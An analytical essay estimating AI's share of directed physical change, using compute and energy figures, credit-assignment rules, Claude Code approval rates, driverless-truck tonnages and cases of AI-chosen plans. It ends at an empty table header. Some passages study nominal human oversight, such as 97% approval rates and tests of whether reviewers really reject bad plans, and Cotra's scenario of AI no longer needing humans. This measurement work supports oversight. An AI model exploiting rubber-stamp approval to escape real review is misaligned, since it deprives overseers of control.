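Computing capacity is a useful measure mainly because it can change before any physical change occurs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while world energy supply grew by 1.7%. Companies have to install chips before AI systems can use them to plan mines or route trains, so capacity sets an upper limit on how much these systems could decide in the near future. The limit is very loose. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is above the plausible range for a human brain, but it had no software that could do most of what a person does.

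The number of operations isn't even a reliable measure of how much text AI systems produce. Epoch AI calculated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips ran the same language model, they could produce 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a second when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million when it contained 128,000. Output thus varied 40-fold with the length of the requests alone. The relationship also changes over time as efficiency improves. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

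A count of tokens would still not show how many decisions were made. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a chatbot prompt takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, but an answer of that size could be a decision about where a mine blasts next or a birthday poem. Ostrovsky also notes that many of the savings AI could bring to heating, cooling and power grids would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than the language models that now drive demand for electricity. If so, the AI systems that direct the most physical change may account for a small part of AI's computing. AI companies also use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training of the models they release.

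Most thinking has no effect on the outside world either. The time-use data allow a rough correction for this on the human side. If people spend 14% of their time changing the world outside themselves, and their brains use power at a steady rate, the brain power behind those activities is about

164 GW × 0.14 ≈ 23 GW.

This is less than the 30 GW for AI chips, but that doesn't show that AI is ahead, because only the human figure has been corrected. Correcting the AI figure would require knowing what share of AI computing goes into planning, controlling or making physical things, which can't be worked out from chip sales. Companies that run AI models could estimate this share by sorting a sample of requests into the 24 types that Fajzel and colleagues used for human activities. A request to schedule a concrete pour would then count as construction, as would the hours of the people who pour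 it.

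## Dividing credit between humans and AI

Sorting AI requests by purpose would show how much computing goes into planning concrete pours, but not whether the AI or the engineer chose the pour that went ahead. Deciding that requires a rule for assigning credit, and the answer depends heavily on which part of the work the rule covers.

### Four stages of direction

A directed change involves setting a goal, choosing a plan and carrying it out. Someone may also be able to stop the work at any point. Suppose a town builds a school that weighs 10,000 tonnes. The council decides it needs places for 600 pupils and picks the site. Design software lays out the rooms, sizes the frame and selects the materials, but the architect redraws the hall and entrance by hand, and these make up a fifth of the mass. Driverless machines place 1,000 tonnes of the foundations, and people do the rest. Only the council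 and the site manager can halt the work.

| Stage | What someone settles | AI share of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Whether to build, for how many pupils and where | 0% |
| Choosing the plan | Layout, frame and materials | 80% |
| Carrying it out | How each load gets into place | 10% |
| Being able to stop it | Whether the work continues | 0% |

Every tonne passes through all the stages, so AI's shares of the stages can't be added together. Their average is 22.5%, but it would be meaningful only if there were a reason to weight the stages equally. If the contractor replaced its crews with robots that followed the same drawings, AI's share of carrying out the work would rise to 100%, yet the town would get an identical school. Because a change is directed when an agent selects it over alternatives, the goal and the plan matter most. Carrying out the work matters only where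 the drawings leave something open, such as the route of a cable.

The boundary between goal and plan also depends on point of view. The school is the council's goal, but to an education ministry it is part of a plan for teaching children. A workable convention is to treat what the paying client asked for as the goal and everything the client left open as the plan.

In software, people already split the stages this way. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes "scoped task delegation", in which a person gives a coding agent a bounded task and defines what counts as finished, then stays available to interrupt but is mostly uninvolved. The person keeps the goal and the power to stop, and the agent does the rest. The power to stop can also pass to an agent, as in Osmani's example of Codex Auto-review, which sends certain final approvals to a second agent.

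AI agents can do far more of the work on a project than the human who directs them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two large software projects in which a researcher spent one or two hours writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure success. The agents then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. At 160 working hours a month, that is at least 240 hours of work for each hour of guidance, although the researcher also had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going. If credit were divided by hours worked, the researcher would get almost none, even though neither project would have existed without their request.

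### The removal test

One way to compare the two parties is to imagine taking each of them away. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed this idea in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. Cotra asks how far a sector's output would fall if no human could work in it, and defines three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** the loss from removing humans first drops below 100%, so the machines can just barely produce something by themselves.
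- **Parity:** removing the AI systems first costs more output than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the humans left.

Computers are past supremacy in chess. A person teamed with a computer can still draw against a computer playing alone by deferring to the machine on every move, but the person uses resources without improving the play. Machines have not even reached adequacy in farming, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm. Yet Cotra estimates that farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without their machines.

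The two losses in farming therefore add up to more than 190%. The sum can exceed 100% because each loss is measured separately against the output that people and machines achieve together, so crops that need both are counted in both losses. The sum can also fall below 100%. If a mine's crushing plant limits it to 100 tonnes an hour, and either people or software alone could keep the plant 90% busy, removing either one reduces output by only 10%, and the two losses add up to 20%.

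Nobody can run this test on a real sector. Cotra points out that adequacy could go unnoticed, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely cope. A strike or a software outage gives some evidence, but mostly about the first few days. A mine might stop completely when its dispatch software fails, but might recover most of its output given a month to train drivers.

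The answer also depends on what replaces the party that is removed, whether humans or AI. Redwood Research restates parity as the point at which firing all the humans in a field would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. For physical industry, it allows a short period to repurpose robots and factories. Mining companies had been running driverless trucks for over a decade by 2020, so under this definition a mine would keep those trucks and lose only its newer software. The measured loss could be much smaller than if the mine lost every automatic system.

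### Shapley shares

The removal test gives one loss for humans and one for AI, but these losses need not add up to the total output, as shares of credit must. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to assign credits that do add up. Each party's credit is the output it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

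Suppose a mine produces 100 units with people and AI together, 70 with people alone and nothing with AI alone. If people arrive first, they add 70 and the AI adds 30. If the AI arrives first, it adds nothing and people add 100. The average for people is (70 + 100) ÷ 2 = 85, and for the AI it is (30 + 0) ÷ 2 = 15. In general,

human credit = ½ × [*H* + (*T* − *A*)]

AI credit = ½ × [*A* + (*T* − *H*)],

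where *T* is the output together, *H* is the output of humans alone and *A* is the output of AI alone.

Some years later the mine still produces 100, but people alone could manage only 20 and the AI alone could manage 60.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output together | 100 | 100 |
| Humans alone | 70 | 20 |
| AI alone | 0 | 60 |
| Loss from removing humans | 100% | 40% |
| Loss from removing AI | 30% | 80% |
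| Human credit (Shapley) | 85 | 30 |
| AI credit (Shapley) | 15 | 70 |

The AI has passed both adequacy and parity, and its credit has risen from 15 to 70. Only part of this rise comes from better software. People working without the AI might now produce less because the new trucks have no cabs and the old drivers have retired. That drop would have raised the AI's credit from 15 to 40 even if the AI had remained useless by itself.

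With two parties, AI overtakes people under both rules when it could produce more alone than they could. AI's credit minus the human credit is *A* − *H*. The removal test gives the same difference, because the output lost without AI is *T* − *H* and the output lost without humans is *T* − *A*. If what each party could produce alone at the mine changed at a steady pace between the two dates, the crossover would come about 64% of the way through, when each could produce about 38 units alone.

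If neither party can produce anything alone, both losses are 100% and the Shapley credits are 50% each. Neither measure can then distinguish a mine where the AI planned everything from one where it only unlocked the trucks each morning, provided that nobody had another way to start them.

The rules no longer agree if a statistician counts more than two parties. Suppose the mine needs its managers, its drivers and its AI to run. If they count as three parties, each gets a third of the credit, so people get 67% in total. If the managers and drivers count as one party, people get 50%, even though the mine hasn't changed. The removal test gives a tie between all the humans and all the AI in both cases. A national statistic would need to fix the number of parties at two, or a company could raise the human share by reorganising its departments.

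Beyond supremacy, when AI produces more alone than with people, people's Shapley credit can become negative. If the mine produced 100 with people and AI together, 110 with AI alone and 5 with people alone, people would get ½ × (5 − 10) = −2.5 and the AI would get 102.5. Negative credit makes sense as a measure of usefulness, but it is a very strange measure of direction, since those same people may have decided that there should be a mine.

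### Credit for output and credit for choice

In a hypothetical mine, software decides which metal to sell and where to dig, then tells each worker through an earpiece what to do next. Nothing moves without the workers, but they could run the mine at 70% of its present output if the software disappeared. These numbers are the same as in the early mine, so people again get 85% of the credit and the AI gets 15%, although the workers now decide almost nothing.

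The opposite error is just as easy to make. If an owner decides to mine copper and then leaves for a year while software runs the mine, the owner's absence doesn't reduce output, so neither rule gives any credit for the decision. Both rules also miss decisions that change the work without changing the tonnage. If the software would dig the same amount in a different valley without people, removing them doesn't reduce the tonnage, so they get no credit for the choice of valley.

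These rules measure dependence, which is worth knowing for its own sake. The loss from removing humans is close to a direct measure of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues think people get from being needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss the most extreme version, in which every human has died and AI systems have to keep growing their own population. Cotra thinks this self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Even if Lee is right, AI systems could still choose most of the world's building plans while people pour the concrete.

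### Adoption and empowerment

Counting how many projects use AI would be simpler, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such counts mix empowering and disempowering uses. If everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would consider it a valuable service, and they might be right. A builder who uses software to draw up ten designs in an afternoon may build a house much closer to what the family wanted.

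The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. It also considers formal measures of power, which roughly count how many outcomes a person could bring about, but says they can mislead. For example, someone with an unlabeled remote control for the universe has every option available but is not particularly empowered.

That example leads to one of the post's better suggestions, to check how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types a prompt and picks from the results, which the post compares to curation. A commenter adds that a piano is empowering in a way that programming sound waves directly is not, although the programmer can in principle make any sound.

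On a building project, it is easy to test whether an architect can predict what design software will do. Before the software shows its plan, an examiner could give the architect four candidates and ask which one the software will propose. An architect who is right only 25% of the time is doing no better than guessing. But people can predict the tides without controlling them, and a client may be delighted with a human architect's design that they could never have predicted. A low score is mainly a warning that people are setting goals without knowing what those goals will produce.

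The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered. This is easy to do, but there is now evidence that people's own ratings sometimes indicate the opposite of what is happening.

### What people hand over

That evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the AI might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human grader's.

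The paper illustrates these risks with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade the person that the forest is scrubland, or press them into caring less about the forest than they really do. Or the person, short of time, might ask the AI to write their public comment, which then fails to express their view. In each case, the record of the decision would show that a person took part, but not what went wrong.

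Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. At least 13,172 conversations, just under 1% of the sample, carried a moderate or severe risk that people were handing over value-laden actions. Typically in these conversations, the AI wrote a complete script, often for a message to a partner or relative, and the user accepted it with a word like "perfect". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

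The grading scheme puts help with technical tasks under "none", even when an engineer lets Claude choose every beam in a bridge, so the grades don't show that people make the decisions in technical work. The researchers also don't consider losing a skill disempowering in itself, as when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They measure whether people's beliefs and actions remain true to their own values, and AI could direct a great deal of construction without affecting that.

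In self-reports, people seem able to report an action they regret, but not a false belief they still hold. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often because they regretted doing so. Risky conversations became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or different people began leaving ratings.

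The best data on delegating whole tasks come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's research, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern, with experienced users stepping in when something looks unusual. These users no longer choose each step and rely more on their ability to stop the work.

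Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest one in a thousand AI agent runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Agents have improved since then, and the longest runs are probably longer now. The paper concludes that people give AI systems less latitude than the systems could handle. If so, a measure based on what AI can do would overstate what it directs.

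### When approval is only nominal

A person who approves every step may not be directing all of them. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (August 2026), which draws on Anthropic's data, reports that users approved 97% of the individual commands that Claude Code put to them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

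The bits used earlier to measure optimization power show how little selecting this involves. A filter that lets through 97% of proposals contributes

−log₂(0.97) ≈ 0.044 bits

for each one it passes. About 23 approvals therefore amount to a single choice between two equally likely options. Users were readier to reject a whole multi-step plan than a single command, which suggests that they do more of their real choosing at the planning stage. That is also where a rejection has most effect, because one rejected plan can remove dozens of commands.

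If an assistant is good at proposing what its user wants, even a careful user will approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is paying attention. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for attention by sending people examples that they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. If a site manager approves 97% of ordinary digging plans but rejects nine out of ten bad ones, the manager is actually reviewing the plans. If the manager also approves 97% of the bad plans, the software is making the decisions.

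A comment on the post points out that this test mostly catches failures that are expected and easy to define. People may notice a problem and do nothing because they fear liability, or their organisation may respond too slowly. At a mine, where every idle hour costs money, a manager could recognise a bad plan and still let it through. So a fair test would count a rejection only if it would have changed the plan in time. The examiner would also have to withdraw the bad plans before anybody dug.

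### Whether a faithful AI directs anything

Suppose the council's design software does exactly what the council asks and has no aims of its own. One view is that the software directs nothing, because the outcome depends on what the council asks for. If the council had asked for a hospital, the software would have drawn one. People don't credit a crane with choosing where the beam goes, and it is hard to see why a more capable tool should count differently as long as it follows instructions. On this view, the better AI systems follow instructions, the more of the world's physical change people direct.

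The other view compares the software with the human architect who used to do the same work. The architect also followed the council's instructions faithfully, and people would say that the architect chose the design. If software makes the same choices from the same brief, it is odd to say that the council now makes them, or that nobody does.

We can measure how much the brief settles in bits. If a million designs would fit the site and 10,000 of them meet the council's requirements, the brief supplies log₂(100), or 6.6 bits of selection. Picking one of the remaining 10,000 takes another 13.3 bits, about twice as many. These figures depend on what counts as a different design, as they did for the bricks. Some of the remaining choices, like the arrangement of stones in a spoil heap, also matter to no one, so they don't count as direction.

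Credit for choosing a plan seems to belong to whoever supplied the standard that separated it from its rivals. Suppose a council uses software to design a school. If the council asked for the cheapest design that met its requirements, then the council selected that design, even though it needed software to find it. If the council didn't mention daylight, and the software gave every classroom large south-facing windows because of patterns in its training, then the software selected the windows. Crediting the software's developers instead seems wrong, because they usually had no particular school in mind, and the same rule would credit an architect's university with the architect's buildings.

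A faithful AI therefore directs the outcomes that its instructions leave open and that it chooses by its own standard. This makes faithfulness less reassuring than it sounds. As people give shorter instructions for larger projects, the AI will make more of the choices without disobeying, though people may want it to.

### A rule for a statistician

The following rule applies separately to goals and plans. A tonne counts as AI-directed at either stage if an AI system made the choice using a standard that no person had given it, and no person made a real choice to accept the result.

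1. Draw a sample of directed changes, such as building projects or sections of a mine, with each one's chance of selection proportional to its mass. Every item in the sample then stands for the same number of tonnes.
2. For each item, write down the goal that the client set and the main choices that the goal left open.
3. Use design files, logs and interviews to record whether a person or an AI system settled each choice. If the records don't show it, write "unknown".
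4. Where an AI system made the choice and a person approved it, test a sample of approvers with plans that would work but that conflict with what they want. Subtract the share of good plans they reject from the share of unwanted plans they reject. The result is the proportion of approvals to count as human choices.
5. Publish the shares for goals and plans separately, along with who was able to stop the work. List the losses from the removal test beside them as a measure of dependence.

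The subtraction in the fourth step assumes that some approvers examine plans properly and make no mistakes, while the rest reject the same small share of good plans as of bad ones. The subtraction gives people too much credit, because rejecting an unwanted plan takes less thought than choosing the best of several acceptable ones.

Suppose a statistician samples 400 projects and simplifies each to one overall plan. People chose the plan in 240 of them, software chose it and a person approved it in 120, and 40 are unknown. In a test with 100 unwanted plans and 100 good ones, approvers reject 35 of the unwanted plans and five of the good ones, so 30% of approvals count as real. The AI share of plans is then

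120 × 0.7 ÷ 400 = 21%,

with a margin of about four percentage points either way for errors in the sample and the approval test. People directed 69%, and the remaining 10% is unknown. If AI systems set none of the 400 goals, their true share of goals is very probably below 0.75%. Without the approval test, the AI share of plans could have been anything from zero, if every signature counted as a choice, to 30%, if none did.

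## Estimating AI's share today

AI affects the physical world through data centres that use energy and materials, driverless machines that move things, and AI systems that choose some of the plans that people and machines carry out. Only choosing a plan makes a change AI-directed, and this effect has the least data. The three effects need separate tallies, because a single figure for "AI's share" would mostly reflect whichever one was easiest to measure.

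### The footprint

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 figure at 415 TWh, about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, which implies a world total of about 27,700 TWh. World demand grew by 3% in 2025, so data centres' share rose to about 1.7% that year.

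Many data centres mainly store files, stream video or run company accounts. To estimate AI's part, we can use the IEA finding that electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025. If those sites accounted for the whole increase of 70 TWh, they used 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. If other data centres grew by 10%, AI-focused sites used *a* TWh in 2024, where

1.5*a* + 1.1 × (415 − *a*) = 485.

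This gives *a* ≈ 71 TWh, or about 107 TWh in 2025. AI-focused sites therefore used roughly 0.4% to 0.7% of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 gives a higher upper limit. Drawing that much power for a year would use 263 TWh, or 0.9% of world electricity. Actual use in 2025 was lower, partly because companies installed many of the chips during the year.

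The estimated 107 to 263 TWh of electricity is 0.06% to 0.16% of the world's 600 EJ of primary energy. If all of that electricity came from coal and gas power stations that turned 40% of their fuel's heat into electricity, the fuel burned would be 0.16% to 0.4% of primary energy.

AI's share of human-made mass is even smaller. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives 5,000 to 10,000 cubic metres of concrete and 500 to 1,000 tonnes of structural steel for a data centre of 10 megawatts (MW). At 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre of concrete, that is 1,250 to 2,500 tonnes per MW, so 30 GW of AI data centres would weigh 38 to 75 million tonnes. If all human-made objects now weigh about 1.4 trillion tonnes, AI data centres account for 0.003% to 0.005% of that mass. Their share of new construction is larger, because AI's power use has been doubling every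 year. If builders added half of the 30 GW in 2025, the new buildings made up about 0.05% to 0.1% of that year's growth in human-made mass.

Forecasts of cement demand suggest a lower figure. Hebert (2025), in *Data Center Market Analysis*, expects US data centres of all kinds to need close to a million tonnes of cement over three years, while the number of sites grows from 5,426 to nearly 6,000. That is about 1,700 tonnes per new site, roughly what the Texas figures imply for a 10 MW data centre. New AI sites are often tens of times larger, so either big sites need much less concrete per MW or the forecast is too low. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (2026), the environmental group RMI expects data-centre expansion to use two million tonnes of cement through 2030, and the world makes about that much every four hours.

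The buildings are also a small part of AI's use of materials. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a study by the French company Mistral AI, which found that data-centre construction accounted for 1.5% of the raw-material impact of one of its models. Mistral weights materials by scarcity, so the metals in servers count for much more than concrete. The largest sites cover several square kilometres of land. A hundred sites of five square kilometres each would take up about 0.03% of the world's built-up land.

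The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. The data centres they build are human-directed rather than AI-directed change, because company boards choose to build them and planning authorities choose whether to allow them. A data centre would belong in the tally of AI-chosen plans if an AI system picked the site and nobody seriously reviewed the choice.

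Electricity use is a poor proxy for choices. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), but most of that text would change nothing physical.

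### Work done by driverless machines

Haul trucks in mines are the best-documented driverless machines, because their makers advertise how much they have carried. These figures are running totals, so finding a yearly flow means subtracting one total from a later one. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) gives 8.6 Gt by 20 September 2024, and Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026) gives just over 11 Gt by 6 January 2026:

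(11 − 8.6) Gt ÷ 1.3 years ≈ 1.9 Gt a year.

This estimate is plausible because Caterpillar's *Milestone* projected 1.4 Gt for 2022, when the fleet was smaller. With about 820 trucks, the estimate comes to 2.3 million tonnes per truck a year.

Komatsu's figures are inconsistent. Komatsu (2024) announced in July 2024 that its customers had hauled more than 10 Gt and were adding over six million tonnes a day, or 2.2 Gt a year. But Komatsu (2026) put the total at just over 11.5 Gt in April 2026, an increase of only 0.9 Gt a year. The July 2024 total is probably wrong. Heavy Equipment Guide reported a Komatsu total of 7.5 Gt for the end of February 2024, and reaching 10 Gt five months later would have required each truck to haul more than three times as much as Caterpillar's do. Without the July total, the increase is 4 Gt in just under 26 months, or 1.9 Gt a year. That is about 2.2 million tonnes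 per truck per year, close to Caterpillar's figure.

China has the most driverless trucks, though they are generally smaller. EACON, the largest Chinese supplier, reports in *World's First Autonomous Mining IPO Draws Top-Tier Cornerstone Lineup* (2026) that its trucks moved 308 million cubic metres of material in the latest year. At two tonnes per cubic metre, that is about 0.6 Gt. EACON had 55.5% of China's driverless mining trucks, so if the others hauled as much per truck, they moved another 0.5 Gt.

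| Fleet | Trucks | Gt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | 820 | 1.9 |
| Komatsu | 1,000 | 0.9–2.2 |
| EACON | 2,580 | 0.6 |
| Other Chinese fleets | 2,100 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3.9–5.2 |

People move roughly 250 to 450 Gt of rock and soil a year, so driverless trucks haul between 0.9% (3.9 ÷ 450) and 2.1% (5.2 ÷ 250) of it. The 250 to 450 Gt range is for 2015, but uncertainty about earthworks affects the estimate more than a decade of growth does.

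The tonnages all come from companies that sell the trucks or the software. These companies may count the same rock twice if one truck takes it to a stockpile and another takes it on to the crusher. Independent analysts count trucks rather than tonnes. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) found 5,684 worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. Its count includes trucks that are equipped to run without a driver but may not yet do so. EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives about 6,000 active trucks in China alone. Outside China, GlobalData's count of 1,841 is close to the combined 1,820 that Komatsu and Caterpillar claim. The difference of about 2,000 trucks in China has little effect on the tonnage, because that many trucks hauling as much as EACON's would move about 0.5 Gt a year, or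 0.15% of the world total.

AI's share is far smaller when measured by mass times distance. EACON's trucks drove 61.8 million kilometres in the year. If a typical load is 80 tonnes, they made 7.7 million trips averaging eight kilometres, and were loaded for half of that distance. If all driverless mine trucks carry their loads four kilometres, the 5 Gt they move each year amounts to about 20 Gt km, compared with more than 100,000 Gt km for international shipping.

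#### What the trucks decide

The software in a driverless truck controls steering, braking and when to give way, but usually not where the load goes. EACON's interim results describe plans to use AI agents to upgrade truck dispatching "from manual operation to intelligent autonomous decision-making", so people evidently still do much of the dispatching. The company also describes itself as still introducing "end-to-end" driving, in which one trained model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking.

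The older fleets probably rely even more on fixed rules. Komatsu began selling its system in 2008 and Caterpillar in 2013, before learned driving systems were in commercial use. Early trucks followed surveyed routes using satellite positioning, though some of their obstacle-recognition equipment may now use machine learning. The makers publish tonnes hauled but no breakdown of the control software, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of the 5 Gt involves AI in the modern sense.

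The same problem affects industrial robots. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports that five million were in operation in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation defines an industrial robot as automatically controlled and reprogrammable, so a welding arm that repeats one movement all day counts. About two-thirds of the robots now in use were installed before 2023. According to All About Industries, the federation presents generative AI as a step away from purely rule-based control, which suggests that rule-based control is still the norm.

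Robots also show why tonnes handled can mislead. If each one lifted a five-kilogram part 200 times an hour for 5,000 hours a year, together they would handle 25 Gt, about five times as much as the driverless trucks haul. But many robots would lift the same part in turn, and if each moved it two metres, mass times distance would total only 0.05 Gt km.

#### Roads and fields

AI's share is still tiny on public roads. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counts about 8,000 driverless taxis in some 20 cities in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. It also reports the first commercial driverless freight trucks on US roads. The world has about 1.3 billion cars, so if a driverless taxi covers ten times the distance of an average car, these taxis account for about 0.006% of the distance cars travel.

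This tally includes only machines that work without a person at the controls, because a looser definition of "driverless" would greatly increase the total. About half of the new cars sold in 2025 can control their own steering and speed, although the driver has to stay in charge. Large ships use autopilots for most of an ocean crossing. If holding a course counted, machines would already move most of the world's freight by mass and distance.

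Tractors that steer themselves along a set line with the farmer in the cab have been common for years, but driverless tractors are still rare. The world has 15.7 million square kilometres of cropland. If a driverless tractor works ten square kilometres a year, about 15,700 of them could work 1% of that land. The share they work today is probably below 1%, though no manufacturer publishes a figure that would confirm this.

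### Plans that AI systems chose

In one of the clearest cases of AI control over equipment, Google let a system from its subsidiary DeepMind run the cooling in several data centres in 2018. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

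AI also helps design the chips. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a system that places blocks of circuitry on a chip and learns from scores for wire length and crowding. Google has used it in several generations of its own AI chips, although other researchers dispute whether it outperforms human engineers using conventional software. The physical change is small in any case, since ten million chips of 50 grams each would weigh 500 tonnes, less than two loads for one of Komatsu's larger trucks.

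In a self-driving laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out. For 17 days in 2023, robots at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab mixed and heated powders, using recipes that software drew from earlier papers and revised after failures. The lab's researchers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds, though other chemists disputed that these were new materials. The researchers had picked the targets with the help of computer calculations, and the samples fit in crucibles.

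AI agents have also commissioned physical work from people. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude looked for suppliers, chose much of the stock and set the prices. It could also pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the shelves. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claude ordered a batch of metal cubes and sold many at a loss.

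The shop is the smallest of these cases by energy, but it comes closest to AI-directed change under the attribution rule for statisticians, which credits an AI system only when it chooses by a standard that nobody gave it. Google told the cooling system to save energy, and the chip designers told their system to keep wires short. Each system found a plan, but people supplied the standard. Anthropic told Claude to make a profit, but Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, which that goal doesn't explain.

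#### A range for the total

These cases show that AI systems choose some physical changes, but the combined mass of those changes is too small to show up in any world total. A fuller estimate has to include AI control of ordinary buildings, grids and factories. The available figures for these mostly describe AI's potential effects rather than its current ones. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. Its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills is the largest barrier.

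AI manages more energy than it saves. If it typically saves a tenth of the energy it manages, it would have to manage 130 EJ to save 13 EJ. If today's adoption is between 1% and 10% of that potential, AI systems would choose the settings for 1.3 to 13 EJ a year, or 0.2% to 2% of primary energy. Both the savings rate and the adoption range are guesses, and an error of a factor of two in either would change the estimate by a factor of two.

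A reasonable upper estimate is that AI systems chose the plan for 1% of the mass or area of buildings, earthworks and crops in 2026. Engineers use AI far more widely, but most use it to draft or check parts of a plan. Much of the concrete that builders poured in 2026 also followed designs from a year or more earlier, when AI systems were less capable. If software also assigned every driverless truck its load, AI-chosen plans could cover up to about 3% of moved earth.

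The stricter rule excludes most of this share. A program that assigns trucks to keep the crusher busy is applying the mine's standard, just as a cooling system applies its owner's. If, in half of the AI-planned building projects, people left the deciding standard open and barely reviewed the result, the strict share would be 0.5% of new mass. For energy, owners nearly always set an explicit target, so 0.1% seems a generous upper limit.

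Small domestic choices may add more to AI's share than any industrial case. When someone asks an assistant what to cook or where to plant a hedge and accepts the first answer, the assistant decides a physical change by its own standard. If 80 million people a day, about 1% of the world's population, each spent an hour carrying out such a suggestion, that would be 0.3% of the 27 billion hours a day that people spend changing the world outside themselves. Measuring change in tonnes would miss most of these hours.

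### What adoption figures can show

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) collect published figures on AI investment and adoption, robots, data-centre electricity and jobs, and calculate growth rates and ratios from them. They want to find out whether the conditions exist for an economy in which people share economic activity with AI agents and machines.

Adoption figures vary greatly with who was asked. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021. In a McKinsey survey for the same year, 88% of organisations used it in at least one part of their business. Gondauri and Batiashvili sensibly keep the two figures separate. They distinguish between using AI, building it into regular work, and delegating tasks to it, and acknowledge that they do not directly measure delegation. They treat industrial robots as capacity for physical action,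 not as autonomous agents.

Their compilation shows that companies are rapidly acquiring the means to hand over decisions to AI, but not that they have done so. Every one of these indicators could also rise if people used AI only to write emails and summarise meetings. For example, an adoption survey counts a mining company once, whether it uses AI to write a newsletter or to plan a mine. Investment has the same weakness, and Gondauri and Batiashvili point out that the $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024 may include mergers and share purchases, which don't pay for anything new to be built.

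Their sector-by-sector list of what to collect next is the most useful part for measuring direction. It includes how often people override automated systems and how complete the systems' logs are. An override rate for mine dispatching would be more useful than another survey of how many mines use AI.

### The shares side by side

The table gives low and high shares for each measure. For footprint, the moved-earth row adds earthworks at twice the weight of the materials, and its low value uses the cement forecast. The energy figure for driverless machines assumes half a litre of diesel per tonne hauled and an average of one kilowatt per robot for 6,000 hours a year. Its high value includes the fuel needed to generate the robots' electricity. These machines' share of new objects is a rough allowance for robots' part in making the world's new cars, which weigh about 0.14 Gt a year.

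| Measure | AI footprint | Driverless machines | Plan chosen by AI | Plan chosen by AI's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
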